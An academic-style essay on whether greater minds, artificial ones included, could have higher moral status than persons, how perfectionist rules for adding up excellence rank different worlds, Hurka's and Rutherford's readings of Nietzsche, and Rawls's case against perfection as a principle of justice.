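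Agar nevertheless thinks that higher statuses probably exist. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and there is no limit to how far practical reasoning could improve beyond the human level. He thinks it unlikely that there would be three statuses in the range we know and none in the vast range above it. His inference rests on three examples, whereas scientists who look for intelligent life on other planets have only one to generalise from.

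But a series can end. The law in many countries treats infants, older children and adults differently, and nobody infers that people of 60 must have a further status with extra votes. Each step in Agar's series also added a new capacity, first feeling (sheep) and then reasoning (persons). If the series continues, we should expect the next step to require another new capacity. That fits McMahan's suggestion but gives little reason to think that more intelligence alone would raise a being's status.

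### The view from below

Most people think human beings have higher moral status than animals because of our mental capacities, so it would be awkward if differences in mental capacity stopped mattering just above our level. McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that a single threshold should have all humans and any greater minds above it and all animals below.

Suppose that supra-persons, whose minds would surpass ours by more than ours surpass a chimpanzee's, had the same moral status as we do. A gap of that size would then not be enough to create a difference in status, so we could not rank ourselves above chimpanzees just because the gap between us and them is large. We would have to show that it is a special kind of gap. Appealing to species would not help, since supra-persons might be different enough from us to be a new species. McMahan also thinks it would be odd if we needed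 a biologist to tell us their moral status.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises a further problem, about where the threshold lies. Suppose we could score the capacity that gives beings their status, with the threshold at 5. A dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. On the usual view, the child has the same status as the adult, and both stand far above the dolphin. But nobody can explain why the threshold should be at 5 rather than 4 or 6, so it seems wrong for so much to depend on it. Calling the threshold vague does not solve the problem, because the vague region has edges that are just as hard to justify. Rawls's circle does not solve it either, since we still have to decide where to draw it.

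The paper proposes keeping thresholds but letting them make only a moderate difference to beings close to them. The child's interests should then count for only somewhat more than the dolphin's. If the adult and the child have equal status, the same is true of the adult's interests. So we can't hold both that all persons are equal and that persons are far superior to every animal, and the paper recommends giving up the second claim.

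This would also limit how far the status of greater minds could exceed ours. Any threshold above us would be just as hard to locate, so crossing it should make only a moderate difference. If all beings between one threshold and the next had equal status, even a mind far above that threshold would have only moderately higher status than a person.

### Three routes to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which a being might matter more than we do. One is to have much more of something that already gives us moral status, such as the capacity for pleasure, for rational thought or for a flourishing life of friendship, work and play. This is the most obvious route for a perfectionist, but Schwitzgebel treats it the most cautiously. We do not think that people with intense joys and sorrows matter more than calm people, or that more rational or creative people matter more than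 others. So on a plausible version of each theory of what gives us moral status, anyone who has enough of the relevant capacity has full status, and greater minds would be our equals.

Schwitzgebel thinks greater minds could still take priority over us in two ways. They might have so much more of the capacity that the difference becomes one of kind, as it would beyond Douglas's weak threshold. Or they might have the same status as we do but more at stake, so that in practice their interests often outweigh ours. A defence of equal status does not rule out this second possibility.

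A being might instead have a capacity that we lack and cannot imagine. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain but cannot consider ethical norms. Some property might be as far beyond us as ethical norms are beyond sea turtles, and it might give its possessors a higher moral status. Someone who thinks that status depends on only one thing, such as pleasure, can reject this possibility, but someone who thinks it depends on several things has no clear reason to assume that humans have all of them. Objective-goods perfectionists who base status on the excellences on their list are in the second position, because a list with no single principle behind it may be incomplete.

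Schwitzgebel's remaining route depends on how we count people. Equality usually means giving each person the same weight, but an artificial person might split into a hundred copies and later merge some of them back together. If each copy had a vote, the person could multiply the night before an election and merge afterwards. If all the copies shared one vote, a copy that had lived separately for years would have no say of its own. Schwitzgebel thinks there may be no definite answer to how many people such a being is, and that we might treat it as one for some purposes and give it more weight for others. Splitting is no longer entirely hypothetical, since Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with copies of itself, though whether any of them had moral standing is a separate question. This route does not require greater minds to be better than ours, since a being that split into a hundred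 copies of an ordinary person would raise the same problem.

### Whether the threshold is principled

We would benefit if greater minds had the same moral status as we do. That is a reason to examine the arguments for equality carefully, but it is not evidence that they are wrong. Greater minds would have the opposite bias. Agar thinks we should defer to them if they are sincere, as he defers to better mathematicians who tell him that 0.999 recurring equals 1. But a student can learn to follow the proof, and mathematicians gain nothing if she accepts it. If greater minds told us that they deserved more for reasons we could never grasp, we could not tell whether they had moral insight or had made an honest mistake in their own favour.

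In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) defends Rawls's range property by arguing that we should ignore differences in ability above the threshold. The argument appeals to "opacity respect", the idea that respecting people involves treating them as agents without measuring the abilities that their agency depends on. This explains what would be insulting about a government that tested citizens' reasoning and gave the best reasoners more rights. It does not explain where the threshold should lie, since we have to look at a being's abilities at least once to find out whether it is an agent. Opacity would also be hard to maintain towards an artificial mind whose engineers tested its abilities every day.

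Buchanan's appeal to accountability seems more promising. Two people who sign a contract are equally bound by it, even if one is a much better lawyer. Similarly, if a greater mind and a human being can each ask the other to justify what it does, neither seems to gain a higher standing by being better at giving justifications. This is a reason to accept a strong threshold, and it doesn't depend on the threshold being convenient for us.

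However, this argument protects us only if greater minds can explain themselves to us. If their reasons were as far beyond us as ours are beyond sheep, they might be accountable to one another but not to us in any way we could use. The argument also does not cover people who cannot give or respond to reasons. Rawls's appeal to potential covers most infants, but he admitted that people who permanently lack the relevant capacities may present a difficulty. If we include them because they are human, as many people would, accountability is not the only basis of equal status.

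The difficulty is greater for perfectionists. There is no obvious point at which more excellence stops being better, so a perfectionist who bases moral status on excellence has no principled reason to cap status at the human level. She would also have to give the physicist higher status than the other patient. It is more plausible to base status on something else, such as accountability or the capacity to suffer, and to treat excellence as a separate value. She can then say that a greater mind has a more excellent life than ours without saying that we owe it more.

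### Why Agar would not create such minds

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status than ours "post-persons", and argues that we should avoid creating them even if they would always treat us as we deserved. We think it acceptable to feed carrots to rabbits and to experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. By the same reasoning, post-persons might be entitled to sacrifice us for their own benefit, and not only in emergencies. We could not expect much in return, since doctors would not put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list for an expensive Parkinson's treatment, even though monkeys had suffered in its development. We would have a complaint only against whoever created the post-persons. Agar thinks that nobody has a duty to create such beings, so the simplest way to deal with their needs is never to create them.

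This argument assumes that we are entitled to treat animals as we do. If painful experiments on monkeys are wrong, they give us no reason to think that post-persons could rightly experiment on us. Douglas suggested to Agar that a small difference in status might matter only in emergencies. Agar replies that thresholds separate wide ranges of ability, so the differences in status are likely to be large, but that is less convincing if thresholds are as arbitrary as they seem. But his argument needs only a moderate risk of very bad consequences, and he compares it to the case for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Perfectionists who want as much excellence as possible may be more likely to dispute his claim that we have no duty to create greater minds, whatever their status would be.

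## Adding up excellence across many lives

The aim of "as much excellence as possible" is fairly definite for one person, who should know and achieve all she can, but less definite for many people. Doubling the number of mathematicians and doubling what one mathematician understands both produce more excellence, and we cannot use a scale for ranking individuals to determine which is better.

Suppose we could score the excellence in every life on a single species-neutral scale. World A contains 10 billion people who each score 10. World B contains 1 billion people who each score 90. World C contains a single mind that scores 1,000.

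### Four rules

To rank the worlds, we need a rule for combining scores. If a world contains n lives with scores e₁, e₂, … eₙ, four simple rules are:

- Total: e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ
- Average: (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Maximax: the largest of e₁, e₂, … eₙ
- Sum of squares: e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²

The last rule is a weighted sum, in which a life with twice the score counts for four times as much.

| Rule | World A | World B | World C | Best world |
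|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 billion | 90 billion | 1,000 | A |
| Average | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | C |
| Maximax | 10 | 90 | 1,000 | C |
| Sum of squares | 1 trillion | 8.1 trillion | 1 million | B |

People who agree that understanding is good in itself, and agree on how each life scores, can still disagree about which world is best if they combine the scores differently. "More intelligence is better" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule for combining them.

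The weighted rule can favour any of the three worlds, depending on the weights. If we raise each score to some power before adding, a power of 1 gives the total, and A ranks highest. B overtakes A once the power passes about 1.05, and C overtakes B at about 8.6. As the power rises further, the rule behaves more like maximax.

### Totals and averages

In *Perfectionism*, Hurka considers summing, averaging and maximax, among other rules. He rejects summing because enough lives with almost no excellence would outweigh any number of excellent ones. Under that rule, a trillion lives that each scored 1 would beat all three worlds. Derek Parfit called the corresponding result about welfare the "repugnant conclusion", and Hurka finds the result even more repellent for excellence.

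The average avoids that result but has other problems. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, pointed out that "the average" could mean any of six rules, depending on whether we add or average across people, whether we add or average across times, and which we do first. He was writing about happiness, but the same choices arise for excellence.

One version averages the total happiness in each life across every life in history. Hurka imagines that lives have so far contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, but that future lives will contain only 90,000 because winter will disappear. On this version, we should stop having children and let humanity die out, even though future lives would be far happier than any life today, which he puts at 1,000 units at best.

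Another version averages across the people alive at each moment and then adds up those averages. Under this version, humanity could continue, but if almost everyone enjoyed 1,000 units a year and one man enjoyed 900, it would imply that we should kill him.

Now suppose that the mind from world C came to live among the people of world B. If we averaged excellence across everyone alive at each moment, we would have a reason to kill all billion people, since each of them would pull the average down. If we averaged across all lives, past and present, killing them would not raise the average, because their lives would still count, but the view would imply that they should have no more children. World C has a high average partly because nobody else lives there, which is a strange thing to count in its favour.

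### Maximax

Maximax does not require killing the billion people, since the best life is equally good with or without them. But it gives no reason to keep them alive either, unless they are useful to the greater mind. A variant that breaks ties by comparing the second-best individuals, then the third-best, and so on, ranks the world that contains them higher.

Hurka attributes to Nietzsche the maximax rule, which tells a society to make its most excellent members as excellent as possible. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2014), he says that this rule is at least intelligible for excellence, whereas the idea that a society should make its happiest members as happy as possible has no appeal at all. Someone who would never trade a billion contented people for one ecstatic person may still feel drawn to a world that produces one Newton.

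Most of that attraction disappears if we change the numbers. Maximax ranks a single mind at 1,000 above a billion minds at 999. Each of the billion would understand almost everything the single mind does, so the second world would also reach great heights of understanding, and its minds could discuss what they understand with each other.

Hurka also considers a "single-peak" rule, which values the first achievement of a good above later ones. This rule may be closer to what draws people to world C. We admire the first ascent of a mountain more than the fiftieth, and a world in which nobody reached the top would lack something. Unlike maximax, the single-peak rule can still assign some value to later ascents. Under this rule, a greater mind would add little by repeating what we had done, but a lot by understanding something nobody had understood before.

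### Judging a life by its peak

The scores in the example are for whole lives, so they already combine each person's good and bad years. As Haji explains, Hurka's *Perfectionism* distinguishes "lifetime value", which depends on a person's perfection at particular times, from "global value", the quantity we should promote, according to perfectionism.

Suppose a tennis player performs at a level of 90 for ten years and then at 30 for ten more. The later years raise her total from 900 to 1,200 but lower her average from 90 to 60. They make no difference if we judge her career by its peak, which amounts to applying maximax to the moments of a life.

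According to Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a Portuguese translation of a 2007 essay, Nietzsche comes closer to judging lives by their average excellence than by their peaks. His Zarathustra urges people to die at the right time and not to hang on like apples that stay on the branch long after they taste best. If only the peak counted, hanging on would make no difference. Hurka adds that a few remarks are not enough to credit Nietzsche with a strict averaging view.

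Hurka observes that nobody would say extra happy moments make a life worse, yet people often think a sporting or artistic career is better if it ends soon after its high point. It is easy to mistake this judgment about a career for one about a whole life. A fan may wish the champion had retired at the top, but she may still have been right to go on playing a game she could play well. Averaging the excellence in her whole life would mean counting her healthy old age against her.

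The choice of rule also affects comparisons with artificial minds. Most people's powers decline before they die, so averaging counts against long human lives. A mind that improved every year would do well under all three rules.

### Whether enough is enough

Someone who dislikes all these results might say that we need only ensure that lives are excellent enough. Hurka thinks a similar view is right for happiness. If you have had a good lunch and are not hungry, you do nothing wrong by passing up a free chocolate bar, and nobody else has to fetch it for you. But he finds the view implausible for excellence. Someone like Bach or Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and it would be odd if their duty to develop their talents ended there. Hurka thinks that duty is, if anything, stronger for people with more talent.

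This is persuasive about people who already have the talent, but it does not show that anyone has a duty to create a being with more talent. Einstein's duty to do physics did not give his parents a duty to have him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also suggests that a threshold fits objective-goods perfectionism better than human-nature perfectionism. On the objective-goods view, a successful life may require only a certain amount of friendship, knowledge and aesthetic experience, so falling short of one's full potential need not be a failure.

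### Weights

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weighted rules like the one that favours world B. It calls them "prioritarian", although philosophers usually use that word for the opposite policy of giving priority to the worst off. On a simple version, a life with twice the excellence has twice the value, so worlds are ranked by their total excellence. On a complex version, it has more than twice the value, because each extra point counts for more the higher one's score already is.

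If value is the square of a person's level of excellence, raising someone from 9 to 10 adds 19 points of value, raising someone from 99 to 100 adds 199, and raising the greater mind from 999 to 1,000 adds 1,999. One more point for the greater mind is therefore worth about as much as one more point for each of 105 people at 9. But ten trillion lives at 1 would still have more total value than world B, so squaring only increases the number of lives needed to reach the repugnant conclusion, and no finite weight can prevent it.

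The weights may belong in the scores rather than in the rule for adding them. If each life in world B scores 8,100 and each life in world A scores 100, simply adding the scores ranks the worlds exactly as the sum of squares does. The two approaches differ only if we can measure excellence independently of how much we value it, as Hurka tried to do with extent and dominance.

### Diminishing value of extra lives

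Another compromise gives less value to each additional life as the population grows. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) says that many of us think adding people does more good when there are few than when there are many. *Population Ethics* explains that such theories approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. Hurka defends a view of this kind about excellence in *Perfectionism*.

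A simple formula with this shape multiplies the average score by n / (n + k), where k sets how quickly extra lives stop mattering. If k is 1 billion, world A gets about 9, world B gets 45 and world C gets about a millionth of a point. C beats B only if k is below about 10, which would mean that a world with ten lives already had about half the value it could reach by adding lives at the same average. Few people would accept that about excellence, so this compromise favors a solitary genius much less than the average does.

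It does not protect ordinary people completely, because once a population is large, its value depends mostly on the average, so adding lives with lower scores can make the world worse. If k is still 1 billion, adding the people of world A to world B would lower the value from 45 to about 16.

### Sharing resources

These rules also determine how to divide resources among people who already exist. Hurka says that whether a version of perfectionism favours equality depends largely on which states it counts as good. In *Perfectionism*, he discusses two kinds of argument for spreading resources widely, one from diminishing returns and the other from co-operation.

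Suppose 200 hours of teaching can be divided between two equally talented students, and each student's excellence is the square root of the hours she gets. If they share equally, each scores 10. If one gets all the hours, she scores about 14 and the other scores 0. The total is higher with sharing, by 20 to 14. The sum of squares is 200 either way, because squaring cancels the diminishing returns. Under maximax, it is better to give all the hours to one student, chosen at random if necessary, and Hurka points out that this holds even when everyone's talents are equal.

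Diminishing returns are a good reason for equality among people of similar ability, at least if we judge by total excellence, but a much weaker one when abilities differ greatly. If one student gained ten times as much excellence as the other from the same teaching, the total would be highest if she had about 198 of the 200 hours.

### How one person's excellence helps another's

The argument from co-operation is that people usually become excellent with the help of other people's excellence. A chess player needs good opponents, and a scientist needs colleagues who can find her mistakes. Hurka notes that Bach and Einstein helped others achieve objective goods by giving them beautiful music and a deeper understanding of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar idea to Spinoza, who thought that the most important goods, such as understanding, are not competitive.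 If I understand a proof, that takes nothing away from your understanding of it, and I may be able to explain it to you.

This help can matter far more than the helper's own excellence. If the mind in world C came to world A and taught its 10 billion people well enough to raise each of them from 10 to 11, it would add 10 billion to the total, ten million times its own score. On the total view, almost all the value of the greater mind would lie in its teaching, while on maximax the teaching would add nothing.

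But help of this kind has limits when minds are very unequal. On Hurka's measure of dominance, memorising a law adds nothing to our scores if we cannot use it to explain anything else we know, so a greater mind would add little to them by telling us things we could not follow. It might even lower them by solving every problem before we could. We may also have little to offer in return. A chess grandmaster learns from opponents near her own level but almost nothing from a beginner. We could still build and maintain the greater mind's equipment, but we would then be useful to it as servants, and only until it found a more efficient way to get the work done.

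Hurka warns that moral philosophers are often tempted to avoid hard theoretical choices by making optimistic factual claims that would make competing answers agree in practice. He admires Nietzsche for refusing to do this. Perfectionists who rely on co-operation to reconcile excellence with equality risk doing the same. Their optimism is often justified among human beings, whose abilities overlap a great deal. But it could easily fail between us and a much greater mind, and whether our excellence still counted would then depend on the rule we had chosen.

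According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century British philosopher T. H. Green thought that inequality impedes the perfection of the rich as well as the poor. On this view, people can fully realise perfectionist values only in a society whose members are roughly equal in power and status. If that is true of all minds, a greater mind would have a reason not to dominate us, for the sake of its own excellence. But it could also get the equality it needed by living only among minds like itself.

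## Nietzsche's higher individuals and Rawls's rejection of perfection as a principle of justice

Readers most often credit Friedrich Nietzsche with the view that the best society is the one whose best members are most excellent. On this view, most people matter only as helpers. Rawls quoted him in *A Theory of Justice* as an extreme perfectionist and argued that people choosing fair principles for their society would not make perfection one of them. Scholars disagree about whether Nietzsche held the view and how far Rawls's argument defeats it.

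### Three passages

In his 1874 essay *Schopenhauer as Educator*, Nietzsche says that humanity's one task is to keep producing great individuals. *Nietzsche as Perfectionist* (Rutherford, 2018) quotes the passage, in which Nietzsche also asks how a single life can have the highest value and the deepest significance. He answers that a person must live for the benefit of the rarest and most valuable *Exemplare* (translated as "specimens", "instances" or "exemplars"), not for the majority, who are individually the least valuable.

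He supports this with an analogy from biology. When a species is about to develop into a higher one, he says, its goal lies in the few scattered individuals that favourable conditions have produced by chance, not in the well-being of the mass. Because human beings can become aware of this goal, he argues, they should create those conditions deliberately. Some people find it absurd that one person should exist for the sake of another, but Nietzsche replies that it is no less absurd to settle questions of value by counting people.

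In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), the prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man is something to be overcome, and that human beings will one day seem to the *Übermensch*, or overman, as apes now seem to us. Hurka cites a line in which Zarathustra says he loves those who work and invent to build the overman a house, and who thereby will their own decline. Zarathustra also describes, with contempt, a "last man" who is content with a small, comfortable happiness, rather like the idler who spends eighty years in the sun. The crowd is unmoved by the overman and asks for the last man instead.

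In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche says he is asking which type of human being we should want and cultivate, not what should come after humanity in the series of living things. This suggests that the overman is not a new species, though the name sounds like one.

In section 258 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Nietzsche writes that a good and healthy aristocracy regards itself as the meaning and justification of the society it rules. It therefore accepts with a good conscience the sacrifice of countless people, whom it must reduce to incomplete human beings, slaves and instruments. It must believe that society exists only as a scaffolding on which a select type of being can climb to its higher tasks.

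The essay gives advice to everyone, Zarathustra is a fictional prophet, and the passage on aristocracy describes what a ruling class believes. Much of the dispute over Nietzsche is about whether these texts express a single doctrine.

### Power as the good

Hurka reads Nietzsche as holding that power is the human good and that everyone should promote the greatest possible power in the few people capable of the most. This is the maximax rule applied to power.

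Nietzsche may derive the good from human nature, but from a part of it that we share with other animals. He writes that the will to power is essential to every living thing, and sometimes that it is essential to everything that exists. A human being has more of it than a mollusc, and a mollusc more than a stone. In effect this is a species-neutral scale, with power in the place that Aristotle gave to reason.

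Nietzsche also writes that every animal strives for as much power as it can get, which conflicts with his constant complaints about people who choose weaker lives, for example by nursing a grievance instead of developing their abilities. If they choose such lives because of something in themselves, they are not striving for the most power. Hurka recommends dropping the claim about striving. We exercise power whenever we change the world in pursuit of a goal, whether or not we care about power as such, and some goals take more of it than others. Redirecting human activity for centuries, for example, takes more power than tying one's shoelaces.

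According to Hurka, Nietzsche judges goals by their extent and unity. He values promising because it lets a person fix her own future conduct, and he looks forward to rulers whose will could set aims for thousands of years. He also admires people who "give style" to their characters by fitting their strengths and weaknesses into one plan. Whether the taste behind the plan is good or bad matters less to him than whether it is a single taste.

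These measures are close to Hurka's own extent and dominance, but Hurka also applies his to beliefs, which Nietzsche does not. On Hurka's reading, Nietzsche gives knowledge no intrinsic value. In *Beyond Good and Evil* he says that the falseness of a judgement is no objection to it, and that we should ask how far it promotes life. He also thinks that the best actions are unconscious and that consciousness leads to countless errors. Hurka thinks well of the biologists who studied a single pond near Toronto, because they understood it in detail. Nietzsche would probably have been less impressed, since he called narrow specialists fragments of humanity.

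He even associates cleverness with weakness. In *Twilight of the Idols* he argues that the weak repeatedly prevail over the strong because they are more numerous and cleverer. They are cleverer because people who lack strength need cunning, patience and disguise. So Nietzsche does not support the idea that intelligence is good in itself. He values it when it serves a powerful will, as it does in someone who creates new values for a whole civilisation. A machine that could solve any problem its owner gave it would be a very good instrument, but by his standards that would not make it a higher being.

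The same argument in *Twilight of the Idols* leads Nietzsche to deny that evolution favours the higher types. Hurka notes that Nietzsche thought natural selection worked against them, though some people may think it tends to produce ever higher forms of life. The better endowed a person is, the more complicated the conditions she needs to flourish, and the less often she finds them. On this view, the fact that a kind of being has survived or displaced its rivals does not show that it is higher.

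Nietzsche's history of morality raises a difficulty for Hurka's reading. In *On the Genealogy of Morality*, he says that resentful priests and their followers overturned the values of the ancient nobility and shaped the lives of millions of people for two thousand years. Few goals have had greater extent, but Nietzsche does not present these people as models of excellence. Hurka suggests that Nietzsche could discount their achievement either because it grew out of resentment, and so took its aim from other people's strength, or because it aimed to prevent excellence. The first explanation is closer to what Nietzsche wrote. The second makes the value of an activity depend on its purpose, and Hurka's own theory needed a similar change to deal with the brilliant torturer.

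Hurka also uses the maximax rule to explain what Nietzsche says about selfishness. In a late note, Nietzsche says that selfishness is worth as much as the person who has it. The greatest people should therefore concentrate on themselves, limited only by duties to their equals, while everyone else should give way. Walter Kaufmann, who translated Nietzsche, proposed a less harsh explanation, that Nietzsche thought most lives had no value, so adding them together produced none. But Hurka points out that the aristocrats of section 258 have to reduce other people to incomplete human beings, which would be impossible if those people had no perfection to lose.

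### Whether Nietzsche was recommending it

Rutherford thinks Hurka has turned descriptions of how certain people see the world into a moral theory for everyone. When Nietzsche wrote *Schopenhauer as Educator*, he still believed that nature had a metaphysical goal, to understand itself, and that great individuals fulfilled it. He later abandoned that belief. Even in the essay, the task is to promote the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us", so people are to work on themselves as well as for others.

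Rutherford reads the passage on aristocracy as a report of what aristocrats think. This is only partly convincing, because Nietzsche calls the aristocracy good and healthy and clearly prefers it to what replaced it. But one can think a belief is a sign of health in those who hold it without thinking it is true, or that the slaves have any reason to agree.

Hurka cites section 265 as well, which says that other people must sacrifice themselves to the noble. That sentence also describes the unshakable faith of a noble soul, so Rutherford could give the same answer.

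Rutherford objects more generally that Nietzsche did not believe in objective values. In *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche writes that nature is always without value, and that whatever has value now has it because we gave it. If so, there is no objective good that everyone has a reason to maximise. Rutherford also finds it ironic that Nietzsche, who attacks moralities that tell people to sacrifice themselves for others, would require nearly everybody to do so. Katsafanas (2009), in a review of *Nietzsche and Morality*, also observes that Hurka does not explain why we should care whether someone else's goals are unified and far-reaching.

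In Rutherford's view, Nietzsche is a perfectionist in a more personal sense. A noble person forms an ideal of her own life, in which she has developed her powers further, and holds herself to it. Nietzsche insists that this must be "an ideal of your own, your very own" and could never be everyone's. The distance that aristocrats once felt between themselves and the common people becomes a distance within one person, between what she is and what she could be. She does not need slaves for this, but she does need honesty, courage and a capacity for solitude.

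The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* takes a position between these two. It agrees with Hurka that Nietzsche has an implicit theory of the good in which the flourishing of the highest human beings is what matters. His main complaint about morality is that a single code for everybody harms these people. But it also agrees with Rutherford that Nietzsche claims no special authority for his own values, and it denies that he has a political philosophy. On this account, he wrote to persuade potentially great people that ordinary morality is bad for them, and had no plan for changing society.

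This seems the most plausible of the three, because it explains both why Nietzsche writes with such contempt for the majority and why he gives them no argument. An argument would have to give ordinary people a reason to serve the great, and he rarely tries to give one outside *Schopenhauer as Educator*.

### Exemplars and willing servants

The American philosopher Stanley Cavell argued in 1990 that Rawls had misread that essay. Patton explains in *Cavell and Rawls on the Conversation of Justice* that Cavell objected to the translation of *Exemplare* as "specimens". A specimen is a sample of a class, but an exemplar shows other people something about what they could become. Nietzsche then describes the life of culture as dissatisfaction with oneself and a longing for something higher. Cavell took this to be a future state of the same person, so that living for the most valuable exemplar means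 living for one's own better self. On his reading, each of us has a genius and does not have to serve anyone else's.

James Conant, once Cavell's student, developed this reading further. Hurka replies that Conant leaves out the end of Nietzsche's sentence, which says we should not live for the majority. Between the lines Conant quotes, Nietzsche also draws his lesson from animals and plants, and uses *Exemplar* for ordinary members of those species. This is strong evidence against Cavell's point about translation, but it does not refute everything he says about self-improvement, which is also a theme of the essay.

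Rowthorn (2017), in *Nietzsche's cultural elitism*, rejects both Cavell's reading and Rawls's. He counts 33 uses of the word "genius" in the essay, 18 of which refer to a particular person, and finds only one that clearly treats genius as something everyone has. He adds that elitism does not depend on unequal talent. If a million equally gifted people have a million pounds to spend on culture, they will probably produce more great work by giving ten people £100,000 each than by giving everyone £1.

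But Rowthorn's elite does not rule anybody. Nietzsche divides society into a majority that ignores high culture, a smaller group that cares about it, and a few geniuses who come from that group. The less talented members of the smaller group help the geniuses voluntarily, because it gives their own lives meaning. Nietzsche himself was once ready to help Richard Wagner with his opera house, and later relied on the help of his devoted friend Heinrich Köselitz. Teachers, patrons and editors still serve other people's talents in this way.

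Nietzsche also did not trust the state with culture. Rowthorn reads him as arguing that a state stays strong by training capable people for its own purposes, which takes them away from culture. Rowthorn concludes that Rawls was wrong to see the essay as a threat to justice. That conclusion is well supported only for the early Nietzsche, since Rowthorn admits that Nietzsche's objection to the state was probably practical and that the later works lean towards an elitism that uses force.

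### The strict and moderate principles

Rawls's argument does not depend on whether he read Nietzsche correctly, because someone could hold the view he rejects even if Nietzsche did not. In section 50 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls distinguishes two principles of perfection. According to the strict principle, society should arrange its institutions, and everyone's duties, solely to maximise human excellence in art, science and culture. According to the moderate principle, excellence is one consideration among several, and we have to use judgement to weigh it against the others.

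The moderate principle can still be very demanding. Rawls gives the example of someone who thinks Greek philosophy, science and art justified slavery, assuming the Greeks could not have produced them without it. A gentler version only limits redistribution. It would take money from the opera to meet poor people's basic needs, but not merely to give them more enjoyment.

To test principles like these, Rawls imagines people choosing the rules for their own society in what he calls the original position. A "veil of ignorance" prevents them from knowing their class, their talents or what they value in life. They do know they may have religious, moral or cultural commitments that matter greatly to them, and each wants to be able to pursue them. Rawls thinks whatever they would agree to is fair, because nobody can tailor the rules to suit herself.

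The strict principle of perfection would need a standard for ranking achievements and adding them up, but the people choosing principles of justice have no standard that they all accept. If the standard favoured physics and opera, a person who wanted to spend her life in prayer might lose the freedom to do so. Rawls thinks that they would refuse this risk, just as they would refuse to let an official church decide whose religion was true, and would choose the greatest equal liberty for everyone.

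People who disagree about how to live can still agree on what Rawls calls primary goods, such as rights, income and opportunities, since almost anyone needs these whatever she wants from life. We can know how much income people have without judging whose way of life is better.

Rawls says that one person's work is often beyond question better than another's, and that people's freedom and well-being differ vastly in value when measured by the excellence of what they do. He thinks equal liberty is compatible with this because it does not rest on any claim that people's lives are equally excellent.

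Rawls adds that equal talent would not guarantee equal rights. If we should maximise excellence, equal shares are best only if each further share adds less than the one before, as it did for the two students who divided 200 hours of teaching. He sees little reason to expect this of highly talented people. Suppose instead that a student's excellence were the square of her hours, divided by 100. Two students who shared the hours equally would each score 100, for a total of 200, but one who received all of them would score 400. A society that wanted the highest total would teach only one of them, and under the strict principle the other would have no grounds for complaint.

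Rawls admits that his case against the moderate principle is weaker. He argues that the people choosing would still have no shared reason to adopt it, and that standards of excellence are too unsettled to guide public decisions. He says people tend to appeal to such standards when they cannot show that something does harm, as when they want to ban sexual relationships they find degrading.

The complaint about vagueness is weak. Two pages earlier Rawls says that judgements of value are not necessarily too vague to serve as a basis for assigning rights, and "basic needs" is not a precise term either. The example about sex is a good reason not to let officials enforce ideals by law, but a state can pay for an orchestra without forbidding anyone anything.

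Rawls allows people who care about the arts and sciences to form associations, as religious believers do, and raise money from their members. Citizens may also agree to tax themselves for such things, for whatever reasons they like, as long as nobody pays without consenting. Otherwise, public money for an institute of number theory has to help secure equal liberty and serve the long-term interests of the worst-off, even if understanding numbers is good in itself.

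### Scanlon, Nagel and Cavell

A perfectionist may feel that Rawls has settled the question in advance. If some lives really are more excellent than others, it seems odd to forbid people to use that fact when they choose principles of justice. Scanlon argues in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* that Rawls would be begging the question if he simply deduced his principles from a starting point that excludes ideals of excellence.

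Scanlon thinks Rawls defends a different ideal, on which institutions are just only if we can defend them to each member by what they do for her good, as she sees it. A perfectionist may have a good justification for restricting someone's liberty, but it will usually appeal to the value of a certain way of life and not to that person's good. Scanlon calls Rawls's ideal "cooperation on a footing of justice". He says it explains, without relying on scepticism about value, why perfectionist arrangements seem unjust to so many of us, though it does not refute perfectionism.

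This is a fair assessment. Someone who thinks that great achievements matter more than whether people can accept the arrangements they live under will reject the original position too, so it will not change her mind.

Thomas Nagel, a liberal, defends public support for excellence. In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), he argues that a society should help the best things come into existence and survive, and that this matters as much as giving everyone things that are good enough. He accepts that this means encouraging the unusually gifted, partly through unequal education, and that people's accomplishments will differ as a result.

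Rawls has a strong case against strict perfectionism, but his main argument has little force against Nagel's moderate view. Someone behind the veil of ignorance has good reason not to stake her freedom of religion on a standard of excellence. A small tax that pays for a conservatory, however, does not endanger that freedom. She might reasonably think it unfair to make her pay for music she will never hear, though people make the same complaint about many public projects, and it is much less serious than a complaint about slavery.

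Cavell also claimed, more ambitiously, that democracy needs his kind of perfectionism. Every actual society falls short of its principles of justice, and he thought that citizens need some way of responding to this without making excuses or withdrawing. Wanting to improve both themselves and their society would help. Patton answers that Rawls rejects perfectionism only as a principle for distributing benefits and burdens, which leaves plenty of room for Cavell's personal ideal. Patton also doubts that this ideal is necessary for democracy, since citizens hold many different moral views and can criticise its failures from any of them.

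### Living beside greater minds

Under the strict principle, if humans shared a society with a much greater mind that turned each unit of electricity or land into more excellence than we could, and kept doing so, that mind should receive nearly everything. We would keep our liberties only as long as they added to the total excellence.

The original position seems well suited to preventing this. If the people behind the veil did not know whether they were human or one of the greater minds, they would have reason to reject a principle that maximised excellence, because it would threaten them if they turned out to be human. People who might turn out to be religious have the same reason to reject it. Rawls admits that people's lives can differ enormously in excellence, so a greater mind's superiority would not undermine his argument.

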